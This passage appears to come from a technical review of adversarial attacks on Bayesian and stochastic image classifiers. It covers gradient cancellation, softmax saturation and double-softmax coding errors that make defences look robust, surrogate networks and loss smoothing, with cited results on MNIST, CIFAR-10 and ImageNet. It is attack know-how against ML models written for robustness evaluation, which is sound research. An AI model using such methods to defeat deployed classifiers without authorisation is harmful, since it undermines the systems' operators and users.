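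Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds. They reason that for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a smooth manifold is nearly flat over short distances. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a training point 0.1 along the arc from x differs from x by only 0.005 in the outward direction at x, while one at an arc distance of 1 differs by 0.46. The argument is weaker when the influence of training points falls off slowly with distance. For instance, in a wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs) and no bias terms, the kernel still gives two perpendicular inputs of equal length a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32.

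The theorem also covers only points on M. An attack leaves M as soon as it steps in an orthogonal direction, and the expected gradient can be nonzero off M.

The orthogonal gradient has zero mean, but its variance generally stays positive, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out, so individual posterior samples remain vulnerable. More data do not reduce this variance, because the data give the function's values on M, and in the Gaussian process those values are uncorrelated with the orthogonal slope at a point on M.

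Finally, the guarantee applies only to attacks that use gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues also tested ZOO, an attack that needs no access to the model's gradients, and found BNNs considerably more resistant to it than deterministic networks. But ZOO estimates the loss gradient by querying the model at slightly different inputs. If the expected gradient is zero, this estimate should also be close to zero, so ZOO's failure is not independent evidence that adversarial examples are absent.

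### Data on a line in the plane

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem with a known manifold. The inputs are two-dimensional, but all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and the target is 2x₁²/10 − x₁. They trained networks with one hidden layer using either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) or ordinary stochastic gradient descent, then measured the gradient of the output at 70 points on the line. For the BNNs, they averaged this gradient over the posterior.

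| Training | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.0556 | 0.0613 | 0.0132 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.0976 | 0.0702 | 0.0359 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.1127 | 0.0539 | 0.0479 |
| Ordinary training | 0.4337 | 0.2612 | 0.1234 |

With 512 neurons and σ = 0.4, the average orthogonal gradient in the table is about nine times smaller for the BNN than for the ordinary network. The largest values over the 70 points are 0.0355 for the BNN and 0.2491 for the ordinary network. The average gradient along the line hardly depends on width, and is about 1.2 for this BNN and 1.5 for the ordinary network. So averaging in the BNN suppresses the orthogonal slope but keeps the slope that the data determine.

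The effect of width is less clear. Bortolussi and colleagues write that the orthogonal gradients decrease in wider networks for every σ, but at σ = 0.4 the average rises slightly between 16 and 64 neurons. From 16 to 512 neurons, the average orthogonal gradient falls by a similar proportion under both methods: by a factor of 3.5 under ordinary training and by factors of 2.4 to 4.2 under HMC. The symmetry argument also implies that, if the first-layer priors have equal variances, exact sampling would give an expected orthogonal gradient of zero at all three widths. The nonzero HMC values would then result from a finite number of samples or imperfect sampling, not from the finite width.

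The comparison also sets an average over many networks against a single network. If independently trained ordinary networks had orthogonal gradients scattered around zero, averaging the gradients of about 87 of them would shrink the typical gradient by the same factor of nine. A deep ensemble would have been a more informative baseline.

In the Gaussian process plots, the expected orthogonal gradient is zero exactly on the line for both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, but away from the line it is nonzero and depends strongly on σ.

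### Gradient size and the number of samples

The manifold is unknown for real images, so Carbone and colleagues measured the whole gradient. They trained BNNs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 1.8 million parameters, and its test accuracy was about 95% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers computed the expected loss gradient for 1,000 test images from each dataset, using increasing numbers of posterior samples. Individual networks had gradients far from zero, but the components of the averaged gradients shrank as the number of samples increased and were near zero by 100 samples. They shrank faster with HMC than with variational inference.

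Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the measurement on 250 test images per dataset and again found that the length of the gradient fell as the number of samples increased. Both papers interpret the decline as support for the theory, and attribute the slower decline under variational inference to its cruder approximation of the posterior.

But the length of an average falls with the number of draws whether or not its expected value is zero. Let μ be the expected gradient, and let s² be the variance of a single draw's gradient, summed over all pixels. The average ḡ of N independent draws satisfies

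$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,|\bar g|^2} = \sqrt{|\mu|^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which always shrinks. The following table compares an expected gradient of length 0.1 with one of exactly zero, for s = 1. The last column gives the share of correct signs in the first case, calculated with the same formula as before and assuming that all 784 pixels have equal means and variances.

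| Draws | Typical length, \|μ\| = 0.1 | Typical length, μ = 0 | Correct signs, \|μ\| = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 99.9% |

Up to 100 draws, the two lengths would be hard to tell apart on a plot that starts at 1, even though the attacker has a usable gradient in the first case and only noise in the second. In the first case, the measured gradient shrinks because the noise averages out, so its direction becomes more useful to the attacker as it gets shorter. A falling curve is therefore consistent with the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

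Checking whether the length of the averaged gradient levels off above zero as the number of draws grows is more informative. The dot product of two averages from separate sets of draws would also help. Their errors are independent, so its expected value is |μ|², where μ is the expected gradient. If μ were zero, these dot products would scatter around zero.

The faster decline under HMC is hard to interpret for the same reason. The length of the averaged gradient at a given number of draws depends on both s and μ, so two methods with different spreads would give different curves even if both expected gradients were zero. Dividing each curve by its value at one draw would remove that difference in scale, but the curve for a method with nonzero μ would still level off only after enough draws.

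### From a small gradient to robustness

A small expected gradient does not by itself stop FGSM or sign-based PGD, which ignore the gradient's length. Multiplying the loss by 0.001, for example, makes every gradient a thousand times shorter but removes no adversarial examples. Carbone and colleagues conceded that a gradient with tiny components could still produce an effective attack if its signs remained meaningful, and Bortolussi and colleagues later repeated the point.

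A small gradient of the margin is more informative, because the margin shows how far the model is from a mistake. But many small components can add up. If a gradient of length 0.1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, the absolute values of its components sum to 2.8. If the gradient stays constant, a sign attack with ε = 0.3 can then lower the margin by 0.84. That is enough to fool the model on an image with a margin of 0.5, but not on one with a margin of 5.

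An exactly zero gradient gives no direction at all, but it describes the model only at x. Take two equally likely draws whose margins at an orthogonal distance t from M are

$$m_1(t) = 2 + 20t - 400t^2, \qquad m_2(t) = 2 - 20t - 400t^2$$

The two draws are partners as the theory defines them, because they agree on M and have opposite slopes there. At t = 0, both give the true class a probability of 0.88 in a two-class problem, and the gradient of the mean prediction is zero. At t = 0.1, the margins are 0 and −4. The probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.02, and their mean is 0.26, so the model is wrong. By symmetry, it is also wrong at t = −0.1.

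An attack that starts at exactly t = 0 with the exact average gradient never moves. At t = 0.01, the mean probability falls as t grows, so an attack that starts there can follow the gradient to the adversarial example. A random start inside the allowed box would usually avoid the zero gradient. Sampling noise may have the same effect, because a finite average is almost never exactly zero and a step along its signs moves the image off M. The theorem does not rule out success with either method, but neither is certain to succeed, because in many dimensions a random displacement might not lead anywhere useful.

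If the kernel depends only on the dot product, orthogonal changes of any size leave the posterior mean the same, because (x + tv)·xᵢ = x·xᵢ at every distance t. The zero gradient alone does not guarantee this. The kernel of a wide network also depends on the length of its input, so its posterior mean can change at larger distances even though its orthogonal slope on M is zero.

Real BNNs also average over a finite number of samples. If a model uses the same 100 stored posterior samples for every prediction, its orthogonal gradient is the average of 100 sample gradients, which a white-box attacker can compute exactly. Even when the exact posterior mean is zero, this average is typically about a tenth as long as the gradient of one sample, so averaging provides some protection to first order, but not immunity. If the model draws fresh samples for each prediction, the attacker can't know this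 remaining gradient in advance.

Both papers report that, among BNNs trained with HMC, the more accurate ones were also more robust, based on more than 1,000 networks trained in various ways. The experiments measured robustness with the fast gradient sign method, which takes its direction from the same averaged loss gradient. If that gradient is uninformative, a network can look robust because the attack moves the image in a poor direction, so these results do not settle whether the more accurate networks are actually more robust.

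Däubener and colleagues noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that attacks on BNNs had succeeded despite the theoretical result. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the analysis in the infinite limit, but they doubt that it explains the high robust accuracies in the two papers. They attribute those accuracies to errors in the attacks.

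## Saturation and coding errors that produce zero gradients

Gradients can cancel in the average only if individual draws have sizeable gradients. The exact zeros that Feng and colleagues found were already present in the gradients of individual draws, so averaging over more draws cannot remove them.

### Confident predictions and rounding

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, with p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j). In a two-class network with margin m and true-class probability p, the cross-entropy and its gradient are

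$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla m, \qquad 1-p = \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} \approx e^{-m}$$

As the network becomes more confident, the factor 1 − p shrinks towards zero, and so does the gradient. This effect is called saturation. The margin's own gradient ∇m can stay just as large, so a small change to the image may still change the logits a lot.

In exact arithmetic, saturation would hardly affect sign-based PGD, because it discards the gradient's length. But single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, keeps only about seven significant digits. Once e^(−m) drops below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The last column of this table shows the result of computing p first and then subtracting it from 1.

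| Margin m | Exact value of 1 − p | Value in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the limit at a margin of 16.6 in single precision, 36.7 in double precision and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. With three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard library functions return a loss of exactly zero.

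Only part of the gradient disappears at this limit. In the standard loss, the rounded factor multiplies the gradient of the true class's logit. The other classes' probabilities multiply the gradients of their own logits, and these probabilities stay accurate up to a margin of about 88. Barron and colleagues study training, but an attack uses the same formulas. Between 17 and 88, the attacker can see how the rival's logit responds to each pixel but not how the true class's logit does. If brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's at a rate of 3, the attacker should darken it. An attacker who follows the rounded gradient brightens it instead, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. Above 88, the whole gradient disappears. A two-class network with a single output can lose its whole gradient at 17 because it has no separate rival logit.

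Saturation can also misdirect an attack on a stochastic model when some sampled networks still have usable gradients. Suppose nine networks have a margin of 20 and a tenth has a margin of 2. In the gradient of the mean prediction's loss, each network's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability for the true class. This is 0.105 for the tenth network and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each of the others, so the attack follows the tenth network's gradient alone. Once the attack has fooled that network, the mean probability of the true class has fallen only to 0.9, and the tenth network saturates near p = 0. The attack then stalls, even if the other nine networks would be easy to fool.

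### Why logits grow

The loss log(1 + e^(−m)) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so training tends to increase the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any predicted class. In Barron and colleagues' experiments on modular arithmetic, margins kept rising unless training included weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With weight decay and the default setting of Adam, a common training algorithm, the margins levelled off near 18, just past the single-precision limit. Image classifiers may settle elsewhere, but Däubener and Fischer also saw highly confident predictions in their BNN, so they tried attacks on its logits as well.

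Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that relied on saturation. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T and removes the division at test time, which makes the logits about T times larger. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. In most cases the distilled network's gradient rounded to zero. In the defence's original evaluation, raising T from 1 to 100 cut the attack success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Attacks that avoided the saturated loss succeeded on every image.

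### Rescaling the logits

The simplest repair is to divide the logits by a constant before the softmax. With a divisor of 10, a margin of 20 becomes 2 and the factor 1 − p becomes 0.12. The order of the logits stays the same, so a single network's predicted class does too. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried divisors from 1 to 1,000 on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Without rescaling, almost every gradient component was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack much stronger.

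The right scale differs from model to model and from image to image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply an image's logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, so that the gap becomes t. They choose t to keep the gradient large compared with the rounding error. For a correctly classified image in a two-class problem, the gradient of the rescaled loss is

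$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\,\nabla m$$

The fraction t/(1 + eᵗ) peaks at 0.28 when t is about 1.28. It is 0.27 at t = 1, which an earlier version of the method used, and falls to 4 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 20. Logits can also be too small, so the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies them by 10 to get a stronger gradient.

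Rescaling does not always work. On distilled networks, dividing the logits by T fixed one older attack but left the fast gradient sign method ineffective, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why.

Rescaling a stochastic model's logits can also change its mean prediction, even though it leaves each draw's predicted class unchanged. Suppose three draws have margins of −30, 2 and 2. The true class then has probabilities of 0, 0.88 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.59, so the model is right. Dividing the margins by 10 changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.38, so the rescaled model is wrong. Scoring an attack on the rescaled model would count this as a success even if the image had not changed. Feng and colleagues rescaled the logits by a factor of 100 to compute the attack and scored the resulting images on the original network.

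A large divisor also changes the attack's objective. Each probability becomes nearly linear in its margin, so the attack roughly lowers the average margin over the draws. Attacks that drop the softmax have the same drawback if they average the logit margins, but they are still useful as a check. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes such an attack on an ensemble that averages probabilities. The attack removes the softmax from each network, targets the logit margins and doubles the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

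Another option is to maximise log(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean probability of the true class. This quantity rises exactly when p̄ falls, so the attacker still targets the model's actual prediction. If the code works with logarithms throughout, it avoids subtracting a number close to 1 from 1. With N draws that all have a margin of 20, each gets a weight of 1/N instead of about 2 × 10⁻⁹/N. Unlike dividing the logits by 10, this doesn't help when one unsaturated draw dominates nine saturated ones.

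### Softmax applied twice

Attack libraries usually expect logits and apply the softmax inside the loss function. If the model outputs probabilities, the loss function treats them as logits and applies the softmax a second time. With ten classes and a prediction that is certain and correct, the second softmax gives the true class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or 0.23. The loss is then

$$-1 + \log(e+9) \approx 1.46$$

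If the model is certain of a wrong class, the loss is log(e + 9), or about 2.46. The losses for all other predictions fall between these values. The error is easy to spot because an accurate and confident classifier should have a loss near zero on clean images.

It is easy to apply the softmax twice by mistake in BNN code. A BNN has to apply the softmax to each draw before averaging, so it normally outputs probabilities, while a deterministic network usually returns logits. Both vectors have one entry per class, so the program runs without an error. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in every earlier implementation they examined. They fix it by taking the negative logarithm of the mean probability directly, after adding a tiny constant to avoid the logarithm of zero.

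Passing the logarithm of the mean probability to a standard loss is also mathematically correct, since the softmax of log p is p, but it can be numerically fragile. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose code takes a logarithm, applies a softmax and then needs another logarithm for the loss. The paper describes this as "exceptionally numerically unstable" and gives it as the suspected cause of the defence's gradient problems.

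If one rival class has all the remaining probability, the gradient of the double-softmax loss is

$$\nabla L = -k\,p(1-p)\,\nabla m$$

where k stays between 0.85 and 1.15 for ten classes. The ordinary cross-entropy has the factor 1 − p, which is small only when the true class is nearly certain. The factor p(1 − p) vanishes at both ends. This is particularly damaging to an attack that aims for a chosen wrong class, because that class usually starts with a probability near zero. The ordinary loss has its strongest gradient there, and the double-softmax loss has almost none.

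The damage is harder to predict for an attack that accepts any wrong answer. Because k is positive, the second softmax doesn't change the gradient's direction in this one-rival case, so sign-based PGD on the mean prediction would take the same steps in exact arithmetic. Feng and colleagues, however, write that the second softmax weakens the attack by making the probabilities more uniform. It is more likely to affect attacks that use the gradient's length or compare loss values from step to step.

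The double softmax can partly offset another error. In the earlier example with true-class probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, averaging the ordinary losses gives the fooled draw 83% of the weight. With a double softmax in each draw, its share falls to 11%. The only way to measure how much a coding error inflated robust accuracy is therefore to run a corrected attack.

### Gradients from one random network

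A different fault produces gradients of normal size but for the wrong model, so a check for zeros would not detect it. In the code for one regularised BNN, Feng and colleagues found that the attack computed its gradient on a single randomly selected network when it should have used the expected prediction.

PGD could average out some of the noise if it took small steps and drew a new network at each one. But the same code used a step size of at least 10,000 on images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. After projection, a step that large moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, wherever it was before, so the final image depends only on the gradient signs from the last step. With μ/σ = 0.1, as before, only about 54% of those signs are right, however many steps the attack takes. Feng and colleagues replaced the single network with the mean prediction of 20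 draws and reduced the step size to ε/10.

### Dropout masks and saturation

Dropout masks add noise to the gradient's direction, and EOT can average out that noise. But the masks do not prevent saturation. A network trained to high confidence can have a margin of 20 under nearly every mask, so the factor 1 − p is tiny in each draw and remains tiny after averaging over masks.

Measurements by Däubener and Fischer fit this description. For two CIFAR-10 networks with dropout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the mean gradient of the prediction had an average length of 0.071 and 0.060, respectively. If the prediction were linear, a change of Euclidean length 0.3 could lower the true class's probability by only about 0.02 on average. But an attack of that length cut accuracy from about 93% to 43% and 47%, respectively. The networks were therefore much easier to fool than the gradient at the clean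 image implied, as one would expect if the softmax were saturated there.

The gradient's standard deviation across masks, averaged over the pixels, rounded to 0.0000 for both networks, which suggests that the gradient varied little from mask to mask. But these values are also averaged over 1,000 images, and drawing more masks per attack step still strengthened the attack on the network with dropout probability 0.6, so the masks must have added noticeable noise on at least some images.

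### Measurements that tell the causes apart

To find out why an averaged gradient is small, an attacker can keep the gradients of the N draws separate and compare their lengths with the length of their average. If all draws have gradients of length ℓ and the average cosine similarity between pairs is c, then

$$\frac{|\bar g|}{\ell} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)c}$$

With 100 draws, the ratio is 0.95 for c = 0.9 and 0.1 for c = 0. It falls below 0.1 only if the draws oppose one another more than they would by chance.

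| Measurement | Cancellation | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length of each draw | Large | Near zero |
| Length of the average relative to one draw | About 1/√N or less | Often near 1 |
| Share of exact zeros | Low | High once rounding takes over |
| Cosine similarity between draws | Near zero on average | Often high, but undefined for zero gradients |

An average cosine near zero can mean either that the draws point in unrelated directions or that they form two opposing groups whose similarities of 1 and −1 average out. A histogram of the pairwise values distinguishes the two cases. Exact zeros also need a baseline, because some pixels may have no influence on the network.

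Däubener and Fischer's figures allow a rough version of the length test for two stochastic networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a BNN and an infinite mixture with the same architecture but a different training objective. The mean gradient over 1,000 draws had an average length of 0.52 for the BNN and 0.50 for the mixture. Given the reported spread per pixel, the mean was roughly half as long as a typical single gradient for the BNN and a fifth as long for the mixture. If the expected gradient were zero, the ratio would be about 0.03. The gradients therefore partly cancelled but kept a clear common direction.

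Short gradients in every draw could also mean that the network is insensitive to its input. Comparing the gradient of the loss with that of the logit margin helps distinguish this from saturation. Under saturation, the loss gradient is tiny while the margin gradient has a normal length. If both are tiny, rescaling the logits will not uncover a useful gradient, and the network may be robust near that image. Repeating the calculation in double precision is another quick test, because it restores gradients that single precision rounded to zero at margins between about 17 and 37.

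Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring gradient values throughout the attack. Measuring them only on the clean image would miss draws that saturate later, once the attack has made them misclassify the image.

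## Deterministic stand-ins for a stochastic model

An attacker whose averaged gradient is useless can make the adversarial example on a different network, called the surrogate, and then try it on the stochastic model, called the target. In most work on transfer, the attacker cannot see the target and has to guess at a similar network, but a white-box attacker knows the target's weights and can build the surrogate from them. A deterministic surrogate has no sampling noise and usually needs only one pass per attack step. However, it is a different function from the target, so an example that fools it may not fool the target.

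### The posterior-mean network

The simplest surrogate for a BNN sets every weight to its posterior mean, θ̄ = E[θ]. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* combines this network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x, \bar\theta),\, y)\big)$$

The BNN averages the outputs of many networks, whereas the surrogate averages their weights and computes a single output. If the weights are independent with variances s_j², a second-order expansion around θ̄ relates the two:

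$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(x,\theta)] \approx f(x,\bar\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_j^2}$$

The first-order term drops out because deviations from the mean are zero on average. The surrogate is therefore close to the BNN if the posterior is narrow or the output is nearly linear in the weights.

The paper tested the attack on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST. The researchers trained both with mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution and so stores the means directly. They attacked 1,000 images at ε from 0.05 to 0.25, and the BNN averaged 50 draws for each prediction. The attacks used a loss based on the logits because the networks were often so confident that the cross-entropy gave no gradient.

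One step on the mean network was about as effective as one FGSM step with five draws on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. It was more effective than ten-step PGD with one draw per step, but PGD with two draws per step matched it on Fashion-MNIST and was more effective on MNIST. The times below are for one batch of images.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the mean network | 88 ms | 107 ms |
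| FGSM, 5 draws | 366 ms | 504 ms |
| FGSM, 7 draws | 499 ms | 700 ms |
| PGD, 10 steps, 2 draws per step | 1,521 ms | 2,100 ms |
| PGD, 10 steps, 15 draws per step | 8,507 ms | 14,771 ms |

On MNIST, the surrogate was 4.2 times faster than the FGSM attack of similar strength, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 6.5 times faster. The strongest attacks in the comparison still used many draws from the BNN itself.

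On MNIST, the researchers also compared gradient signs with those of a gradient averaged over 100 draws. The mean network's signs matched on about 70% of the components, more than those of gradients averaged over 1, 5 or 10 draws. If all components were equally large, a step with 70% of its signs right would raise the loss 40% as much as a step with all of them right.

PGD on the mean network worked less well than a single step, because the attack overfitted to that network. Overfitting matters less if the attacker only wants a starting point for PGD on the target.

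The posterior mean also does not undo the cancellation that theory predicts. In the earlier example of a pixel that is black in every image, every first-layer weight attached to that pixel has a posterior mean of zero by symmetry. The mean network's output therefore does not depend on the pixel, even far from the data, where the BNN may respond to it. An attack on the mean network would miss any adversarial example that depends on brightening the pixel.

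### Dropout switched off

For a Monte Carlo dropout network, the surrogate is the same network with dropout off. If each unit stays on with probability ρ, its average activation over masks is ρ times its full activation. Engineers therefore multiply activations by ρ when they turn dropout off, or divide them by ρ while dropout is on.

Suppose two units feed the output of a two-class network, and each stays on with probability 0.5. With dropout off, they contribute 4 and −2 to the margin. With dropout on, a unit that stays on contributes twice as much, so the four equally likely masks give margins of 4, 8, −4 and 0. Their average is 2, the same as the margin of the surrogate, which has dropout off. But the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.88, while the average probability over the four masks is 0.62.

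An example can transfer despite this difference in confidence. If the attacker lowers the first contribution from 4 to 1.9, the surrogate's margin becomes −0.1 and the stochastic model's mean prediction falls to 0.49, so both models misclassify the example. With dropout in earlier layers, the masked activations pass through nonlinear functions, so the average margin no longer exactly matches the surrogate's.

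Switching dropout off removes the noise that the masks add but doesn't prevent saturation, so the attacker may still have to rescale the logits or attack the margin directly.

### Fixed samples and separately trained networks

A single posterior sample is also a deterministic network. Unlike the mean network, it is one of the networks the BNN averages, and it keeps its full gradient in directions where the samples' gradients cancel in the average. The attacker has to assume that the other samples share its weaknesses. Using a few fixed samples makes this assumption safer, but each one adds a pass to every attack step.

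The attacker can also train an ordinary network on the same data. This requires no access to the target's weights, and the attacker can choose a training method that keeps the logits moderate. However, the two networks must have learned similar weaknesses, and using the same architecture does not guarantee that.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested transfer between two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one trained ordinarily and the other trained on adversarial examples. At ε = 4/255, PGD examples made against the ordinary network fooled it on every image, but they fooled the adversarially trained network on only 0.4%. A direct attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded on 32.2%. Using the ordinary network as a surrogate would have missed almost all of the weaknesses that the direct attack found.

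### When an example transfers

Däubener and Fischer's condition for attacks computed with one set of draws and predictions made with another also applies to attacks computed on a surrogate. For a linear classifier, the condition depends only on the direction and length of the change to the image, not on how the attacker found that change. A surrogate therefore doesn't need to reproduce the target's probabilities, as long as its attack direction makes a small enough angle with the direction in which the target's margin falls fastest.

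Real networks are not linear, but the condition can be a good approximation for small changes. Däubener and Fischer checked it on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, using a BNN trained with noisy copies of its inputs. For short attacks, the share of images predicted to be safe was close to the measured accuracy. A stricter condition that allows for curvature was too pessimistic to be useful, and the share of images that met it fell towards zero as attacks grew longer.

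Transfer can fail if the posterior has several distant modes (regions of high probability). For example, in a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·tanh(wx), the weights w = 2, v = 1 and w = −2, v = −1 define the same function. If the posterior gives both equal probability, the mean weights are zero, and the mean network outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have a similar problem because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

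The posterior mean is a more natural surrogate for mean-field variational inference, which usually settles around one mode, than for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which may visit several. The attacker can check the surrogate's accuracy on clean images. If it is much less accurate than the BNN, its gradient is probably a poor guide for attacking the BNN.

A single sample remains accurate in this situation, but it may represent only its own mode. Suppose that half the samples are in mode A and half in mode B, and that all have a margin of 2. A change to the input, computed on a sample from A, lowers the margin to −1 in A but raises it to 3 in B. The true class then has probabilities of 0.27 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.61. The example fools the surrogate and half of the posterior samples, but not the BNN. Using fixed samples from both modes would show that the change has opposite effects in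 A and B.

### Why averaging can make examples transfer better

Work on attacking unseen deterministic networks found that randomising the surrogate helps. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) made many random variants of one trained network, called ghost networks. They added dropout throughout Inception networks and randomly rescaled the skip connections of ResNets, which carry a layer's input past that layer. They set the strength of these changes so that accuracy fell by about 10%. In preliminary tests, turning on only the dropout layers that a network already had did not help.

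The attacks perturbed 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 8/255 with ten gradient steps. The table shows the average success rate on networks other than the surrogate.

| Networks used in the attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 5.3% | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| One fixed ghost network | 1.7% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| 10, a new one at each step | 6.3% | 10.0% | 23.4% |
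| 100, ten new ones at each step | 12.3% | 19.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Inception networks, the surrogate with dropout turned off is the original network. Attacks made on it transferred better than attacks made on a network with one fixed mask, but worse than attacks made on many masked networks together. Using a new ghost network at each step took no more computation than attacking the original, while using ten at each step took ten times as much.

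Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a similar effect with approximate posterior samples. Their training method adds noise to gradient descent and periodically raises the learning rate so the weights can move to another mode. Each attack step uses one sample. With a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet, the success rate on a separately trained ResNet-50 rose from 47.8% with one ordinary network to 78.7% with posterior samples, for the same number of training epochs. On a different architecture, EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 12.8% to 31.1%.

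Sampling from more than one mode also helped. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 76.6% with samples from the first mode. Adding the first sample from a second training cycle raised it to 81.6%, and it reached 87.2% by the end of that cycle.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that averaged gradients can vanish. But, as noted earlier, an average can become more useful as it gets shorter. If N gradients of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of c, and a new network's gradient has the same average cosine with them, then

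$$\cos(\bar g,\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1/N + (1-1/N)\,c}}$$

The square root is the length of the average relative to one gradient, as in the earlier test for cancellation. For c = 0.04, the numbers are:

| Gradients averaged | Relative length | Cosine with a new gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging 100 gradients gives a vector about a fifth as long as a single gradient but 4.5 times better aligned with the new network's gradient. Averaging cancels the parts specific to individual draws and leaves the part common to all of them. If c is zero, there is no common part, and averaging cannot improve transfer to first order.

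Using one draw per step also avoids averaged gradients with very small norms. Each sign step moves the image by the full step size, and the draws' effects combine only as the steps accumulate. The theory of exact cancellation assumes an exact posterior, but these surrogates are collections of slightly altered networks or approximate samples.

Gubri and colleagues also found that on MNIST, between 60.6% and 86.6% of the individual gradients of BNNs trained with HMC or variational inference had vanished before any averaging. They concluded that cancellation does not seem to explain most of the vanishing gradients. They did not find the problem with variational inference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their posterior-sample surrogates had vanished gradients less often than their ordinary networks did. This explains part of the improvement in their attacks with a Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10 and MNIST,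 so not all of that improvement is evidence for averaging.

### Smoothing the target's loss

An attacker can also keep the target and smooth its loss, which is the purpose of the perturbed copies in the attack of Eustratiadis and colleagues. Averaging over these copies estimates the mean loss at random points near x:

$$\tilde L(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

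The attack then follows the general slope around the image in place of the slope at one point.

Suppose the loss along one pixel is x + 0.1 sin(100x). It rises overall, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(100x), is negative at 47% of points. Averaging the slope over noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.05 reduces its oscillating part from 10 to less than 0.0001. With σ = 0.01, the oscillating part only falls to about 6, and the averaged slope is still negative at 45% of points. A finite number of copies leaves some error, so with σ = 0.05 and 16 copies the sign would be right about 71% of the time. If σ is too large, the copies no longer resemble the image and their gradients are uninformative. Eustratiadis and colleagues found σ = 0.05 suitable for their normalised images.

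The four stochastic defences tested all add random noise inside the network. Parametric noise injection (PNI) and Learn2Perturb learn the noise strength, SE-SNN adds noise only in the second-to-last layer, and weight-covariance alignment (WCA) uses correlated noise. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The smoothed attacks use 16 copies and 16 draws per copy.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
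|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

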